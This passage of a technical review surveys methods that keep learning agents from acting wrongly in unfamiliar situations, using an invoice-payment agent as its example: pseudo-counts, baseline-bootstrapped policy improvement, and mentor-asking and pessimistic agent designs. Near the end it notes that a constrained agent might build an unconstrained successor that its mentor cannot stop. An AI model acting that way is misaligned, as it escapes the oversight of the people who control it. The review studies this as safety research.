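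The main change since the Atari work is that researchers now count using a language model's hidden states, which already group many texts by meaning. They no longer have to train a separate model of the inputs, and the extra computation is small. But the hidden states group texts only loosely. Closeness in pseudo-count had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.36 with similarity in meaning, measured using another embedding. After 16 training updates on one branch, the pseudo-counts of other branches with the same reasoning rose by 5.5%, while those of branches with different reasoning fell by 3.2%. This is enough to steer a search, but the rise would be far larger if branches with the same reasoning were counted as the same idea.

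These three methods all use the pseudo-count as a bonus. Reversing its sign would create a penalty that makes the agent more cautious, but gains in accuracy don't show how often an unfamiliar case would look familiar. Zhang and colleagues base a branch's score on its least familiar words. A gate should do the same, since an average over a long invoice would hide one strange line. Some of their other choices help exploration but could hurt a gate. They discard short unfamiliar stretches as noise, and one altered digit in an account number might be such a stretch. They also freeze the coin-flip network after training, so new cases don't add to the counts. An operator who did the same would have to retrain the network before the counts reflected recent experience.

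### When a new case lands beside familiar ones

Every method in this section depends on how it represents a case. If a network gives a fraudulent invoice the same embedding as a genuine one, both get the same pseudo-count under any formula. More data doesn't help, because each genuine invoice also raises the fraudulent one's pseudo-count. This can easily happen with learned representations, because training preserves the distinctions that helped with the training task, and bank details may never have helped. A large language model might represent the two invoices slightly differently, but one changed account number in a page of identical text makes only a small difference, and nothing in the estimator gives that difference extra weight.

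A density model that works directly with the pixels uses the whole picture, but it can still rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained three types of image model, including PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of dogs, horses, trucks and other things. The models gave photographs of house numbers a higher *likelihood*, the probability density that a model assigns to an image, than the kind of pictures they had trained on. A gate that deferred only when the likelihood was low would have let the house numbers through.

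The most probable individual inputs may be nothing like the usual ones. For example, a form might have 100 fields, each of which independently has its normal value 90% of the time and a single alternative value otherwise. The most probable form has the normal value in every field, and is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular form with ten alternative values. But there are so many ways to choose the ten fields that most forms have roughly ten alternative values, and only one in about 38,000 has none. A form with none is therefore suspicious, even though it is more probable than any other single form. Statisticians say that it lies outside the *typical set*.

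Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this explanation for the images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) adds that the failure is most common when the new data are in some sense simpler than the training data. The two accounts are consistent, since the perfectly normal form is also the simplest.

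The remedy is to reject inputs whose likelihood is either much higher or much lower than usual. This typicality test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but it misses unusual inputs that have a typical likelihood. In the example of the forms, any form with ten alternative values passes, even if a fraudster picked the ten fields. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) suggests comparing the results with those of much simpler statistical models, and not using several popular kinds of image model to detect unfamiliar inputs until someone solves the problem.

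The failure doesn't carry over directly to pseudo-counts. When p and q are small, the pseudo-count is roughly 1/(q/p − 1), which depends only on the ratio of q to p, so it stays the same if both are a million times higher. But a simple new image might change the model very little, because the model has already learned to predict smooth patches and plain edges from other pictures. Its pseudo-count would then be too high for a related reason. Whether this happens in a given system has to be tested.

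The experiment needs cases that are known to be new. By the rule of three, the gate has to stop all of about 300 unfamiliar invoices before the company can conclude that the gate passes fewer than 1% of them. The result applies only to the mix of unfamiliar invoices tested. A test on 300 invoices in foreign currencies would show very little about how the gate handles an otherwise familiar invoice with new bank details.

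## Should the agent return to a known policy when the count is low?

The agent should return to a known policy by default when the count is low, provided that the policy is acceptable and covers the kind of case at hand. In simulated tests, agents that returned to a known, or baseline, policy where they had few records avoided nearly all the disasters of agents that optimised freely on the same logs. The mathematical guarantee behind the method is much weaker than it sounds, because it requires millions of records of each action in each situation. The method can also mean that the agent never learns about actions the baseline doesn't take.

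### Why an optimiser picks the luckiest action

An agent that learns from a fixed log usually uses the log as a model of the world. For each situation and action, it treats the average recorded reward and the recorded frequencies of what came next as the true values. It then finds the policy that does best in that model.

Choosing the action with the best record also favours actions whose success rates are overestimated. Suppose ten actions each succeed half the time, and the log has two records of each. Each action has a 25% chance of a perfect record, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten has one. If so, the optimiser will choose that action over a familiar one with 950 successes in 1,000 attempts.

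In a task with several steps, the error spreads. The estimated value of a situation depends on the estimated values of the situations that follow, so an overestimated action makes every step leading to it look better too. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes this spread as a basic difficulty of learning from a fixed log.

A longer log doesn't reliably fix this. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) trained an unconstrained agent on logs from a small grid world. Its average score did not rise steadily with the size of the log, and its worst policies were terrible even when the log was very large. The policy that produced the logs took some actions so rarely that even a big log held only one or two records of them. More data may even have made things worse at first, because the agent assumed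 that actions without records were as bad as possible, and a longer log gives some of those actions one lucky record. When Laroche and colleagues used random actions to produce the logs, the irregularity disappeared.

### Copying the baseline where records are few

"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" proposes a remedy, SPIBB, which needs a log, the baseline policy that produced the log, and a support threshold τ.

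1. The agent counts every pair in the log and marks those with fewer than τ records as rare.
2. For each rare pair, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action.
3. In each situation, the new policy gives all the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.
4. The agent recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats step 3 until nothing changes.

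The table applies one round of this to invoices for incomplete deliveries, with τ = 10. The counts are made up, and the other figures come from a worked example by Laroche and colleagues.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Unconstrained | SPIBB | Capped variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 4 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Hold | 16 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for a corrected invoice | 12 | 3 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
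| Pay for what arrived | 8 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The unconstrained agent always pays for what arrived, based on only eight records. SPIBB keeps the two rare actions at their existing rates and replaces holding, which was chosen 40% of the time, with asking. The ECMO study applied the same rule to treatment records.

SPIBB still takes a rare action in 30% of these cases, whereas the simplest gate would stop them all. This is deliberate, because SPIBB is designed to do no worse than the baseline, which already took those risks at that rate. A company that wants a person to review every unfamiliar case also needs a gate.

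The capped variant may take a rare action less often than the baseline, but never more often. It can therefore stop choosing rejection, which looks bad based on four records. The variant has no safety proof, but it was usually safer and performed better in the tests. In a log produced by a sensible baseline, the rare actions are the ones the baseline avoids, and they tend to be poor. On logs of random actions, where rarity doesn't indicate that an action is poor, plain SPIBB did slightly better.

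### Eight million records or twenty

A new policy is "safe" here if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total reward is no more than ζ below the baseline's. The expected reward is an average over everything that may happen from the start of a task, so a safe policy can still do worse than the baseline on particular kinds of cases.

Using a result from *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Laroche and colleagues first give a count that would be sufficient if every pair in the log reached it:

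N(s,a) ≥ [8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)

Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward and γ the discount. With 25 situations, four actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 8.2 million records of each pair, five times the number of events in the ICPM purchasing log. An agent with that many records wouldn't need a baseline, because the best policy in its model would already be safe.

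SPIBB's own theorem covers logs in which some pairs fall short. With the same probability, the new policy loses at most

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] · √[(2/τ) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)] − (the improvement that the model predicts)

The first term allows for the model's errors on pairs that the agent is free to change. If the model predicts no improvement, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 33 million.

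The grid-world experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. At τ = 20, the first term of the bound is 128. The grid-world baseline scores 0.4 and no policy can score below zero, so the agent can never lose more than 0.4 relative to the baseline, and a bound of 128 is uninformative. The first term falls to 0.4 only when τ reaches about two million.

SPIBB's theorem has some value because it depends on a threshold, τ, that the designer chooses, whereas earlier results depended on the rarest pair in the log, which often had no records. It also shows that the possible error shrinks with 1/√τ. But a designer can't use it to determine whether 20 records are enough, so the evidence for such thresholds has to come from experiments.

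Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduced the required count. The earlier requirement includes the term 2^S because an action might lead to any of the S situations. Wienhöft and colleagues rewrite each step as a chain of two-way branches, much as one can identify a card by asking "Is it the ace?", "Is it the king?" and so on. The policies keep the same values, and the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of situations rather than the number itself. In the example above, 33 million becomes about 18 million. A second bound, based on the beta distribution, is lower still, but they say that even small environments need more than 10 million records per pair, which they call infeasible.

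They therefore tested the bounds indirectly. They ran SPIBB with an ordinary threshold, calculated the loss that its theorem allowed, and found the smaller threshold at which their own bounds allowed the same loss. In the grid world, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. The gain in speed is real, but the unchanged guarantee is empty. For 25 situations, the first new bound lowers a threshold of 20 to about 11, a value that a designer could have tried without a theorem.

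Knowledge of the domain can also reduce the number of records needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relations between the probabilities in a model, so that records of one state-action pair can inform the estimates for another.

### Tests on grids, random environments and a helicopter

In the grid world of Laroche and colleagues, the agent crosses a five-by-five board and earns a reward of 1 in the far corner. A move goes the intended way 75% of the time, backwards 5%, and to each side 10%. The baseline scores 0.4, which corresponds to arriving after roughly 18 steps, and the best possible policy scores 0.6, or roughly 10 steps. The team repeated the experiment 100,000 times, with a new log each time, and reported both the overall average and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

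The capped variant stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, and plain SPIBB did only slightly worse. Plain SPIBB fell below the baseline only when the threshold was very low and the log held just ten trips. Raising the threshold to 20 made both versions more cautious, but they still came close to the best policy on large logs. On logs of random actions, neither version was completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the log held 20 trips or fewer.

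The second test used randomly generated environments with 50 situations according to the main text (25 according to the appendix) and four actions in each. Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline from one that closed 10% of the gap between random behaviour and the best policy to one that closed 90%. With the strongest baseline, SPIBB and its capped variant were the only methods whose worst runs were safe, although the variant became slightly unsafe when the threshold was too low. With the weakest baseline, the unconstrained agent was safer and did better on average, because nearly any change was an improvement and SPIBB kept copying the baseline's poor choices until it had enough records to drop them.

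In the third test, the agent steers a simulated helicopter towards a corner of a field. Position and speed vary continuously, so exact counts are useless. A simple pseudo-count replaces them. Each past record of the same action adds 1 if it is identical to the present case, 0.5 if it is half a unit away, and nothing if it is more than one unit away. A neural network estimated the value of each action and was trained 300 times for each setting, on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps.

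Without a threshold, the network did worse than the baseline on average, and the worst tenth of its runs got the lowest possible score. A threshold of 1 was enough to beat the baseline on average. The worst tenth of runs beat it only at thresholds of about 8 or more, so a designer who looked only at the average would have set the threshold far too low.

Straight-line distance is a sensible measure of similarity for a helicopter, but much less so for invoices or text. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) identify this as the main limitation of SPIBB. They report that pseudo-counts designed for exploration are not robust enough for a cautious agent, which has to catch every poorly recorded case. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that the standard methods take the description of situations as given, and it extends safe policy improvement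 to agents that learn the description along with a model of their environment.

### An error budget instead of a cut-off

In the invoice example, SPIBB treats 12 records of asking and eight records of part payment as opposites. It gives the first action all the freed probability and freezes the second, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget ε for each situation:

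sum over actions of e(s,a) · |new probability − baseline probability| ≤ ε

The error e(s,a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), so changes to rarely recorded actions use more of the budget. If e is exactly 1/√N, SPIBB's change to the invoice policy would use 0.22. With a budget of 0.21, the soft version would stop rejecting invoices, hold 19% of them, ask for a correction on 30% and pay for what arrived on 51%. Its average estimated value is 3.3, compared with SPIBB's 3.0, because it chooses the action with the best estimate more often. The budget limits how far it can shift toward that action, in case the estimate was high by luck.

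In the random environments, the soft version did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It was also less sensitive to its setting. However, its theoretical guarantees are weaker. If the agent makes only one round of changes and each looks like an improvement, the loss is at most εV/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.5 and the discount used before, this bound is 10, although no policy in that environment can lose more than 1. The proof for repeated rounds requires an assumption about how uncertainty carries over from one step to the next, and Wienhöft and colleagues cite a later comparison that found this assumption rarely holds.

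### When nobody wrote the baseline down

A company whose clerks produced the log has a record of their decisions but doesn't know the probability that they choose each action in a given situation. Simão and colleagues estimate each probability from the action's share of the logged decisions in that situation. If a situation has no records, they assume that the baseline chooses each action with equal probability.

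Simão and colleagues prove that estimating the baseline adds a further term to the possible loss. This term shrinks as the number of complete recorded runs grows, but no choice of threshold can reduce it. For 25 situations, four actions and 1,000 runs, it is about 16, so this guarantee is also too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. But in the random environments, the estimated baseline worked about as well as the true one, and on average slightly better. They suggest that random errors in the estimate can help, because the agent exploits situations where the errors favour good actions and avoids the others.

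The helicopter experiment shows more of the downside. Each method was trained on 1,000 logs, and the table gives the results for two log sizes. The true baseline has an average score of 2.27. The "1% level" is the score that 99% of the runs exceed.

| Method | Average, 3,000 steps | Runs above baseline | 1% level | Average, 10,000 steps | Runs above baseline | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
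| SPIBB, true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 1.90 | 3.34 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, network's estimate of the baseline | 2.29 | 58.2% | 1.43 | 2.97 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft version, true baseline | 2.99 | 99.0% | 2.31 | 3.54 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft version, network's estimate of the baseline | 2.48 | 76.0% | 1.71 | 3.30 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Count-based penalty | 0.37 | 0.6% | −0.99 | 3.16 | 87.6% | 0.23 |
| Unconstrained network | −0.77 | 0.1% | −1.00 | 0.25 | 7.6% | −1.00 |

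With 10,000 steps of data, SPIBB performs almost as well with an estimated baseline as with the real one. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline outperforms the real baseline only slightly more than half the time. If a company can recover the rules its clerks followed, it should use those instead of an estimate.

### A penalty without a fallback

The count-based penalty in the table is RaMDP, short for reward-adjusted Markov decision process. It subtracts β/√N(s,a) from the recorded reward, as the caution penalty does, and then optimises as usual. In the grid world, it did very well on average with β at 0.003, but some runs on small logs were catastrophic. At 0.002 or less, the agent behaved as if there were no penalty. At 0.004 or more, it stayed away from the goal because the log had few records of the squares nearby. In the random environments, RaMDP was unsafe whenever the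 baseline was strong or the log was small, and Nadjahi and colleagues found that the agent stopped pursuing the goal there once β reached 0.0035.

Theory doesn't help in choosing β. The formula that Laroche and colleagues derive for their settings gives a value of about 100, more than 30,000 times the value that worked. The method is also supposed to include a test that returns the agent to the baseline unless an improvement is certain. This test failed every time on their logs, so an agent that followed the theory would have kept the baseline.

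The right value of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the helicopter task, where rewards run up to 10, Laroche and colleagues tried values up to 0.1 without success. Simão and colleagues used a value of 1 on logs of 10,000 steps, and the penalty then scored higher on average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline. The earlier attempt therefore failed partly because the values were too small. The table still shows the penalty's weakness, since its 1% level was 0.23 and its performance collapsed on the smaller logs, even with β raised to 1.75.

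Researchers found these settings by running the finished policies in the simulator. A company with only a log can't do that, so a method that works over a wide range of settings is more useful to it than one that needs β to be correct to within a third. Another advantage of SPIBB is that its threshold is a number of cases, so it stays the same if the company starts counting its losses in cents.

When every option is poorly recorded, a penalty lowers the value of all of them and the agent still chooses one, possibly one that nobody has used much, whereas SPIBB can return to the baseline's mixture. A more extreme form of pessimism judges each policy by the worst environment consistent with the log. In the grid world, it produced agents that stayed in the middle of the board, where records were plentiful, and never went for the reward. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*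 had already found this approach overly conservative. Its alternative compares each policy with the baseline in every plausible environment, but solving that problem exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the computation becomes impractical as the environment grows. SPIBB approximates this comparison with less computation.

Offline learning with neural networks uses both ideas, often without explicit counts. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* explains that some methods keep the new policy close to the actions in the data, while others lower the estimated values of actions the data don't support.

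### Bad baselines and actions that nobody tries

Returning to the baseline preserves its faults. If clerks pay one in ten invoices of some rare kind without checking the bank details, plain SPIBB will copy that rate until the count reaches the threshold. The promise to do no worse than before doesn't ensure acceptable performance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this by combining safe policy improvement with a shield, a rule that blocks actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe situation. A shield sets an absolute limit on that risk, but someone has to define the unsafe situations beforehand.

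The baseline may also be no help in an unfamiliar case. Good average performance is evidence about the cases the baseline usually handles, and a low count often means that it has hardly handled this one either. The estimated baseline, for example, would choose at random whether to clear, hold or query an invoice in a currency that no clerk has ever seen. A known policy is a sensible fallback for a rare action in a familiar situation, but in an unfamiliar situation the agent needs somebody who can look into the case.

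SPIBB never learns to take an action that the baseline never takes. Such an action has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB also gives it a probability of zero. If the new policy then produces the next log, the count stays at zero. For example, if clerks have never offered to split a disputed invoice in two, the agent will never offer it either, even if it would settle most disputes. The simple gate has the same flaw if the clerks who receive the deferred cases are the only source of new records.

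Actions that the baseline takes occasionally gain records slowly. Clerks asked for a corrected invoice in 4% of the overpriced cases, so reaching a threshold of 50 records takes about 1,250 such cases. Until then, plain SPIBB keeps asking at the same 4% rate, but the capped variant may not. An action that works 90% of the time fails on its first attempt 10% of the time, and the variant can then drop it permanently because of that one failure. Laroche and colleagues note that their preference for the variant may not hold when an agent learns from a series of logs, where it can be better to keep trying rare actions.

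The agent can also choose wrongly when the count passes the threshold. In the example of incomplete deliveries, SPIBB stops holding invoices altogether on the basis of 16 records. A success rate from 16 attempts has a margin of error of 34 percentage points, so holding may be the better choice, and an agent that never holds an invoice will not find out. A higher threshold makes this mistake rarer. To correct it, somebody has to occasionally take the abandoned action, which a company can accept where a mistake costs little to reverse.

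## When can asking for help prevent irreversible mistakes?

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can avoid irreversible mistakes nearly as well as the person it asks. This requires that advice about one situation also holds for similar ones, and that the person follows a rule the agent can learn. The evidence is mostly proofs about idealised agents. Several of these agents cannot be built exactly, and the bounds on how frequently the others must ask are often too high to be useful.

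### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action and keep the ones that work. They typically guarantee that the average loss per decision approaches zero. An agent that makes a thousand mistakes in a million decisions does well by that standard. But a low average can hide irreversible harm, since a company that can survive a thousand late payments might not survive one payment that empties its account.

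*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of avoiding irreversible mistakes with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can only guess which is which. Some guarantees don't count a wrong guess, because they measure the agent's performance only from the situation it has already reached. An agent in Hell then counts as performing perfectly, since every action there is equally bad.

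A *mentor*, a person or system that the agent can ask what to do, lets it learn about an action without trying it.

### Payoffs that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model this as a series of T rounds. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who then shows the action m(x). The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs:

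μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

If every decision is 99.99% safe, the chance of getting through 10,000 of them is only 37%.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because nobody can see the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

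Those answers would be useless for new situations without an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

If the agent does in situation x what the mentor chose in a similar situation x′, the added risk is assumed to be at most L times the distance between x and x′. Without this assumption, any departure from the mentor could be fatal, so the agent would have to match the mentor every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for some rules that are easy to learn.

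### A mentor whose rule has no pattern

Asking for help can fail even with local generalization. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* gives a counterexample in which situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help predict the safe action in the next section. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle, where its chance of causing a catastrophe is L/(2f).

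Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, L is 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and on average one in 40,000 of these causes a catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is therefore about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid one.

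The theorem covers every agent whose share of rounds spent asking for help shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. For each such agent, the sections can be chosen so that regret approaches 1, the worst possible value, even if the agent knows in advance L and every situation it will face. The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would survive at least about 61% of the time.

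Most mentors are more predictable than this. Suppose a clerk approves every invoice that exceeds its order by no more than a fixed percentage and holds the rest. The agent doesn't know the percentage, but each of the clerk's answers narrows the range of possible values.

Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers fits some rule in the set. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can clear the larger of two invoices while holding the smaller. The rules in the counterexample have a VC dimension of 10,000, the number of sections.

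Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can achieve both aims if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't bunch too tightly in any small region. If an opponent may choose the situations freely, their proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, and it is infinite for cut-off rules on a continuous line. In both cases, the agent has to know the set of rules that the mentor's rule comes from.

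### When the agent asks

The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight and lowers it when the rule's action differs from the mentor's. In most rounds, the agent picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and considers that rule's action. It looks for the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance exceeds a set tolerance, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights accurate.

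Suppose an invoice's only feature is how far it exceeds the order, and the tolerance is one percentage point. When asked, the clerk cleared invoices 1% and 3% above the order and held one 8% above it.

| New invoice | Proposed action | Nearest answer with that action | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% above | Clear | 3%, half a point away | Clears it |
| 5% above | Clear | 3%, two points away | Asks |
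| 7.5% above | Clear | 3%, 4.5 points away | Asks |
| 7.5% above | Hold | 8%, half a point away | Holds it |

At 7.5%, the agent asks before clearing the invoice. The clerk has already answered a case half a point away, but the clerk held that invoice, and the agent measures distance separately for each action, just as N(s,a) counts each action separately. If the clerk clears the invoice at 5%, the agent may then clear any invoice between 4% and 6% without asking.

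One nearby answer from the mentor is enough here, whereas the gates on counts required 5 to 50 records because outcomes depend partly on chance. The mentor's answer is what a trusted person would do, and under the model's assumptions, that person always gives the same answer in the same situation.

Unlike a KWIK learner, which must never predict wrongly, this agent can make mistakes. Learning the mentor's rule limits how many it makes, and the tolerance limits how much risk each one adds. If the risk changes by at most 0.01% per percentage point, a wrong choice within one point of a suitable answer adds at most 0.01%. The tolerance must shrink as T grows so that the total added risk approaches zero.

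The method's weakness is the number of questions it needs to cover the space of situations. If the situations span ten times the tolerance, the bound is about 10 questions per action with one feature, 1,000 with three and 10 billion with ten.

### Actions that change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's actions may have no effect on which situations it meets later, and the proof compares agent and mentor on the same situations. In the 2025 paper, each action influences the next situation, some situations are impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent. The agent also has to earn rewards, so avoiding disaster by doing nothing isn't enough. Regret compares separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same start, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven loses nearly the maximum reward.

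The proof builds the agent in stages, starting with an ordinary learner that sees the right answer in every round and converting it into one that sees the answer only when it asks. Adding the tolerance test gives an agent that avoids catastrophe. The last stage leaves the agent unchanged and proves that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of this kind must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. This is because an agent stays in situations much like the mentor's if its choices hardly change the probabilities of what happens next. It then earns less than the mentor by at most about T times the total added risk.

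Both the shortfall and the number of questions grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features, if one ignores constants and logarithms. For a million rounds and one feature, that is about 32,000 questions. With ten features it is about 534,000, so the agent asks more than half the time. The share does approach zero, but very slowly. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds only barely sublinear in high dimensions and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

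They also point out that the agent needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and nobody has such a detector. In their medical example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure has to place them far apart. Likewise, two invoices that differ only in their bank details must be far apart for the guarantee to cover payment fraud.

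### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) remove the mentor and let the agent abstain, which always earns zero. The agent can also commit, which means following an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut measure unfamiliarity as distance from a central, familiar situation, where committing has a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

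Caution is necessary in this model. If very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, and it may never make up the loss from that one decision.

Caution doesn't help if every situation is equally far from the centre, because the agent has no nearby cases on which to practise. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is 1,000 units from the centre, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999 every time. The agent can find out only by committing once, and it may lose 999 by doing so. If it never commits, it may forgo 1,000 in total. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can keep the average regret close to zero in both cases.

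For less extreme cases, their algorithm draws a trusted region around the centre and divides it into small cubes. It abstains everywhere outside the region. Inside, it commits and keeps a count and an average reward for each cube. It stops committing in a cube once even an optimistic estimate of the average reward, allowing for chance and for differences within the cube, is negative. A low count is therefore a reason to act inside the region, as it is for R-MAX. This risk is acceptable because the region's radius limits how much harm a single mistake can do.

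The number of cubes rises exponentially with the number of features. With the published settings and a million rounds, the region contains about 2,800 cubes for one feature, 600,000 for two and 44 million for three, so with three features most cubes would never contain a case.

This weakens the guarantee. An agent that always abstains gives up at most 1 unit of reward per round. If we set the constants to 1 and ignore situations outside the region, the bound for Liaw and Plaut's agent improves on that loss only after about 24 million rounds with one feature and about 10²⁰ with two. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows L and that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

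### Assuming the worst about new events

The methods so far need a measure of distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) describes an agent, designed by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, that instead uses competing explanations of its experience. The agent has a large set of *world-models*, each of which predicts what will follow any action, and it gives each a probability based on its experience. It selects models in order, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a chosen level β. It values a plan by the worst result that any of the selected models predicts.

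Suppose a supplier's invoice gives new bank details, and the agent considers paying it:

| World-model | Probability | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 60% | 1.0 |
| The supplier changed banks, and the payment will arrive late | 30% | 0.9 |
| A fraudster sent the invoice | 10% | 0.1 |

With β at 0.85, the first two models are enough, and paying has a value of 0.9. With β at 0.95, the agent also has to include the fraudster, and the value of paying falls to 0.1. The agent defers if an estimate of what the mentor would achieve exceeds the value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. It doesn't need a separate detector for unfamiliar cases.

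If the true environment is among the agent's models, the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The safety result concerns events, such as a payment to an account that the supplier has never used before. For any event below a chosen level of computational complexity, some β makes it very likely that the agent will not cause it unless the mentor has already done so.

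This works because an event that has never happened leaves no evidence about its consequences. For every model that fits the record, another makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts disaster. If a short rule describes the event, the second model is only slightly more complicated than the first, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent has to take it into account.

The designer doesn't have to define the event formally and only needs to know an upper limit on its complexity. One of michaelcohen's examples is "Everyone is probably about to be dead". But he warns that the agent is intractable, and that a β high enough to make it safe might make it always defer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, comments under the post that it is unclear whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful.

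### Pessimism with a mentor override

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a simpler design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below.

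If the agent believes that a permanent reward of −L has probability q, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A 20% chance is enough for the agent to ask the mentor for help when L is 9, but only 0.2% is needed when L is 999.

The agent is never the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Every extra bit doubles the L that this requires. The bound on how often the agent defers for safety is proportional to L, so it doubles too. Protection against complicated events can therefore demand a great deal of supervision.

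Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can discover good strategies it would be too cautious to try. The share of time mentors are in charge falls toward zero, but slowly. With the schedule in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 70% around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove how fast the agent catches up with the best of several mentors, which the earlier work did not, and their safety bound is tighter. However, their agent is also impossible to compute. It avoids new events whether they are dangerous or harmless, including any success that its mentors could not achieve and a short program can recognise. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

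### "Has this ever happened?"

Counting requires somebody to choose a list of situations in advance. Asking whether an event has ever happened needs no such list, because it covers every event that a short program can recognise. The fraudster's invoice belongs to a situation with 1,960 recorded payments, but a payment to a new account is a simple event with no precedent. An event can also span many decisions. For example, paying out more than €1 million in a day could be new for the agent even if each payment was routine.

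Every invoice is new in some way, even if only because nobody has handled that exact file before. Such differences matter less because they take a longer program to describe. But many first-time events that are simple to describe are harmless, such as the first invoice on a 29 February, and an agent that asks about all of them will waste its mentor's time.

A precedent is weaker evidence than a success record. If a clerk once paid a new account by mistake, the event has happened, and the first-time guarantee no longer applies. Ebtekar and Cohen partly deal with this through a more general result. Their agent can cause an event for the nth time only if

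n · log₂²(n + 1) > L / 2^(K(E) + C)

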